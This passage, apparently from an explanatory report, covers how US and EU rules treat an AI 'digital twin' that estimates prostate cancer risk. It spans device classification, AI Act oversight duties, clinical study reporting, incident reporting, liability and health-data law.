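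An evolving twin would have to supply this information again after every retraining. It may also fail to meet the second criterion. The FDA expects the information behind a recommendation to come from well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, and one hospital's latest records may not qualify.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, however clear its explanations, because the doctor has no time to check them. The pathology experiment only partly supports the FDA's argument that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Software that advises patients directly is always a device, so a twin that suggests insulin doses to its user is one too.

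### Device classes and the AI Act in Europe

The EU has no similar exemption for software that a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software with a medical purpose for individual patients is a device, and Rule 11 sets its class by the harm that a wrong decision based on it could cause.

| Possible result of a wrong decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm to health | III |
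| Serious harm to health, or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Less serious harm from a decision about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. The rest is in class I, where the manufacturer can usually certify its own product. A notified body has to assess any device in class IIa or higher. A twin that estimates the risk of high-grade cancer would be in at least class IIa, and a notified body could reasonably ask for a higher class because a missed cancer can kill.

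The AI Act imposes its high-risk duties on an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess it. This covers the vast majority of medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Industry associations lobbied for a single route through the device rules, and the European Parliament proposed one, but the final compromise kept both laws in force. The Commission's pending proposal to revise the MDR would again make the device rules the main framework.

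The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties until 2 August 2028, partly because standards bodies had missed their deadlines. By late October 2026 those bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

A twin on the market before August 2028 has to meet the duties only if its design changes significantly after that. This gives companies a reason to release twins early and change them little, which works badly for evolving twins. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but whether a public university hospital counts as a public authority may depend on national law.

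The duties include managing risks, controlling data quality, keeping logs and enabling human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. The provider has to build the twin to allow this, and the hospital has to choose people with the right training and authority.

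Developers can build most of these, such as a button that switches the twin off, and a hospital can check them. Awareness of automation bias is an exception. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had been trained to evaluate AI output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. A hospital could comply by warning its urologists about automation bias without reducing it, so measuring how often they follow wrong advice would be better. The 2026 amendments also softened a general duty to train staff, and providers and hospitals no longer have to guarantee any particular level of AI literacy.

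The MDR also lets a hospital make its own device, such as a twin, for its patients if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs, but the hospital can't transfer the device to another organisation. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), which gives official answers about how the two laws interact, treats an in-house device as outside the high-risk category unless a notified body assesses it. A Heidelberg twin could start as an in-house device, but would need a different legal basis once the hospital shared it with other clinics.

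### One twin through both sets of rules

The rules treat the same prostate twin differently as its role grows.

| What the twin does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Shows PSA results, scan reports and past biopsies | Not a device if it only displays them | Usually not a device |
| Estimates cancer risk from clinical data | Technically a device, but the FDA probably won't enforce the rules | Class IIa or higher, with high-risk duties from August 2028 |
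| Adds an estimate from the MRI images | A device | As above |
| Lists surgery and monitoring in order of preference, using clinical data and reports | May escape if the urologist can review the basis | Probably class IIb or III |
| Tells the urologist to operate | A device if monitoring is also a reasonable option | Probably class IIb or III |

In the United States, regulation increases most when a twin starts to analyze images. In Europe, the largest increase comes earlier, when the twin starts to inform a diagnosis, and its device class then depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A product that is lightly regulated in the United States may therefore face stricter rules in Europe.

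The FDA accepts an ordered list of options as support for a doctor's judgement, but the fourth row deserves caution because the order of treatments is a causal claim, which the doctor can't check by looking at John Smith's data. If the twin learned the order from records in which surgeons chose fitter men for surgery, the urologist can see every input and still miss the error.

Since 2020, Japan's IDATEN system has let companies get approval for a plan of future changes to a device, then notify the regulator of each planned change instead of applying again. It is similar to the American change control plans, and it suits yearly retraining better than continuous learning.

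### Early live studies and trials

A twin that passes its tests on stored records still has to work in a clinic with interruptions, missing files and doctors who may ignore it. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, covers the first small studies in which doctors use an AI system for real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers who follow it report who used the system and what training they had, how it fitted into clinical work, how often users followed it, what errors and malfunctions occurred, and whether use changed with experience.

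For John Smith's twin, such a study might involve four urologists and 200 men. Each urologist would record an estimate before seeing the twin's, then a final decision and the reason for any override. If the twin were wrong for 20 of the men and the urologists followed it for eight of those, that 40% rate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 64%. The study would reveal practical problems but give only a rough idea of how well review works. Researchers can't ethically use wrong forecasts in real care to get more cases, so they would need simulated patients.

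The 2020 CONSORT-AI extension adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Authors should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they selected the input data and handled poor-quality data, what skills users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and what they found when they analysed the algorithm's errors. SPIRIT-AI is the equivalent extension for trial protocols. A trial of an evolving twin would have to report every version, and a trial of an informed twin should also give the edition of each guideline the twin uses.

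Like TRIPOD+AI, these checklists cover only reporting. If a twin recommends treatment, Vallée also wants a clear statement of who is accountable for its advice.

### Reporting incidents

Manufacturers must report serious harm from medical devices. In the United States, they generally have 30 days to tell the FDA. Hospitals there have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. In the EU, manufacturers have 15 days for most serious incidents, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. Harm from a wrong diagnosis can count, even if the device never touched the patient.

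These rules work well for a faulty implant but badly for a probability, because a single bad outcome doesn't show that a probability was wrong. Suppose the twin gives a man a 4% risk of high-grade cancer, the urologist skips the biopsy, and the cancer appears two years later. The forecast may still have been right, since about four in every 100 men with that risk have cancer. But if 35 of 500 men with a 4% forecast turn out to have it, instead of the expected 20, the twin has a fault that no single case would reveal.

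Under the MDR, manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. They can detect such a rise only if someone links the stored forecasts to outcomes and counts the incidents. The AI Act requires hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which is far too short for diseases in which a wrong forecast may take years to show.

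The US regulates risk calculators more lightly, and if the FDA doesn't enforce the device rules for one, its developer may never report that the calculator underestimated risk for a group of patients. A hospital using one should set up its own way to record such errors and send them to the developer.

### Who is liable

In malpractice cases, courts usually compare the doctor's care with what a competent colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this to medical AI in 2019 and concluded that, under current law, the safest course for an American doctor is generally to provide standard care, whatever the software recommends. The law varies by state and country, so the table gives only the likely position.

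| What happened | Where the claim would probably go |
|---|---|
| The guideline recommends a biopsy, the twin shows 4%, the urologist skips it and the man has cancer | The urologist, for departing from the guideline without good reason |
| The guideline advises against a biopsy, the twin shows 40%, the urologist follows the guideline and the man has cancer | The urologist has a defence, but the 40% is in the record |
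| The twin shows 40% because of a software fault, and the man has a biopsy he didn't need and a serious infection | The manufacturer, and perhaps the hospital or the urologist if either ignored a warning |

Doctors may be more likely to be held liable for missing an abnormality if an AI system flagged it. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in invented cases against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When an AI system had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, about 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the software raised false alarms lowered the 73% figure considerably. Participants read short descriptions rather than hearing lawyers and experts at a trial, but the results suggest that a doctor who overrides a twin should record the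 reason, along with the twin's error rates.

If overriding a twin is legally risky, doctors will do it less often, even when they are right. Nitschke and colleagues' statement that the clinician remains responsible could therefore weaken the independent judgement that responsibility depends on. It is also unfair to hold a urologist responsible for faults like the miscalibration above, which no one could see in a single patient.

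Europe's new Product Liability Directive gives patients another route to compensation for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, and the manufacturer stays liable for updates under its control. But an organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer, so a hospital should take legal advice before retraining a bought-in twin on its own patients' data. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made negligence claims easier.

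The hospital and the developer can settle much of this beforehand by agreeing in a contract who tests each version, who monitors the outcomes, who maintains the guideline rules and who pays if either fails to do its part. The urologist would then be responsible for what a urologist can reasonably check, such as whether the facts about John Smith are right and whether the advice makes sense for him.

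### Using one patient's record for another

Using John Smith's PSA to estimate his own risk is part of his care, but copying his record into the digital cohort to improve forecasts for other men serves a different purpose and needs its own legal basis.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), health data are a special category that organisations may process only on listed grounds. These include explicit consent and, subject to safeguards in EU or national law, scientific research and the quality and safety of medical devices. Since 2024, German law has allowed a hospital to use its own treatment data for research and quality assurance without asking each patient, but generally not to share the data with others. The Heidelberg hospital could therefore probably train a twin on its own cohort more easily than join the pooled network that Nitschke and colleagues hope for. Federated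 learning avoids moving the records, but each hospital still needs a legal basis for training on them.

The AI Act doesn't replace these rules. Its 2026 amendment lets developers and hospitals use sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, for example to check whether a twin underestimates risk in one ethnic group, but only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They can't share the data and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. This exception wouldn't cover storing every patient's full record for yearly retraining.

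In the United States, a hospital can use identifiable records for its own quality improvement without asking each patient's permission. Research usually requires the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The federal privacy rule does not cover properly de-identified records. Retraining a twin can look like either quality improvement or research, especially if a company then sells the improved model to other hospitals.

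Consent is hard to reverse once a model has been trained on a patient's data. If a patient withdraws, the hospital can remove their record before the next retraining, but the current model has already learned from it, as have the frozen earlier versions that the hospital keeps for safety. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so a hospital may have to show that nobody could extract a patient's data from it. The hospital should tell patients before they agree that withdrawal will stop future use of their data but may not undo past training.

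From 2029, the European Health Data Space will let approved users train medical algorithms on health records in secure environments, unless the patient has opted out. Evolving twins could then train on much larger cohorts. But if some groups opt out more often than others, the twin will have less data on them, and the hospital may not have enough to check the twin's forecasts for them.
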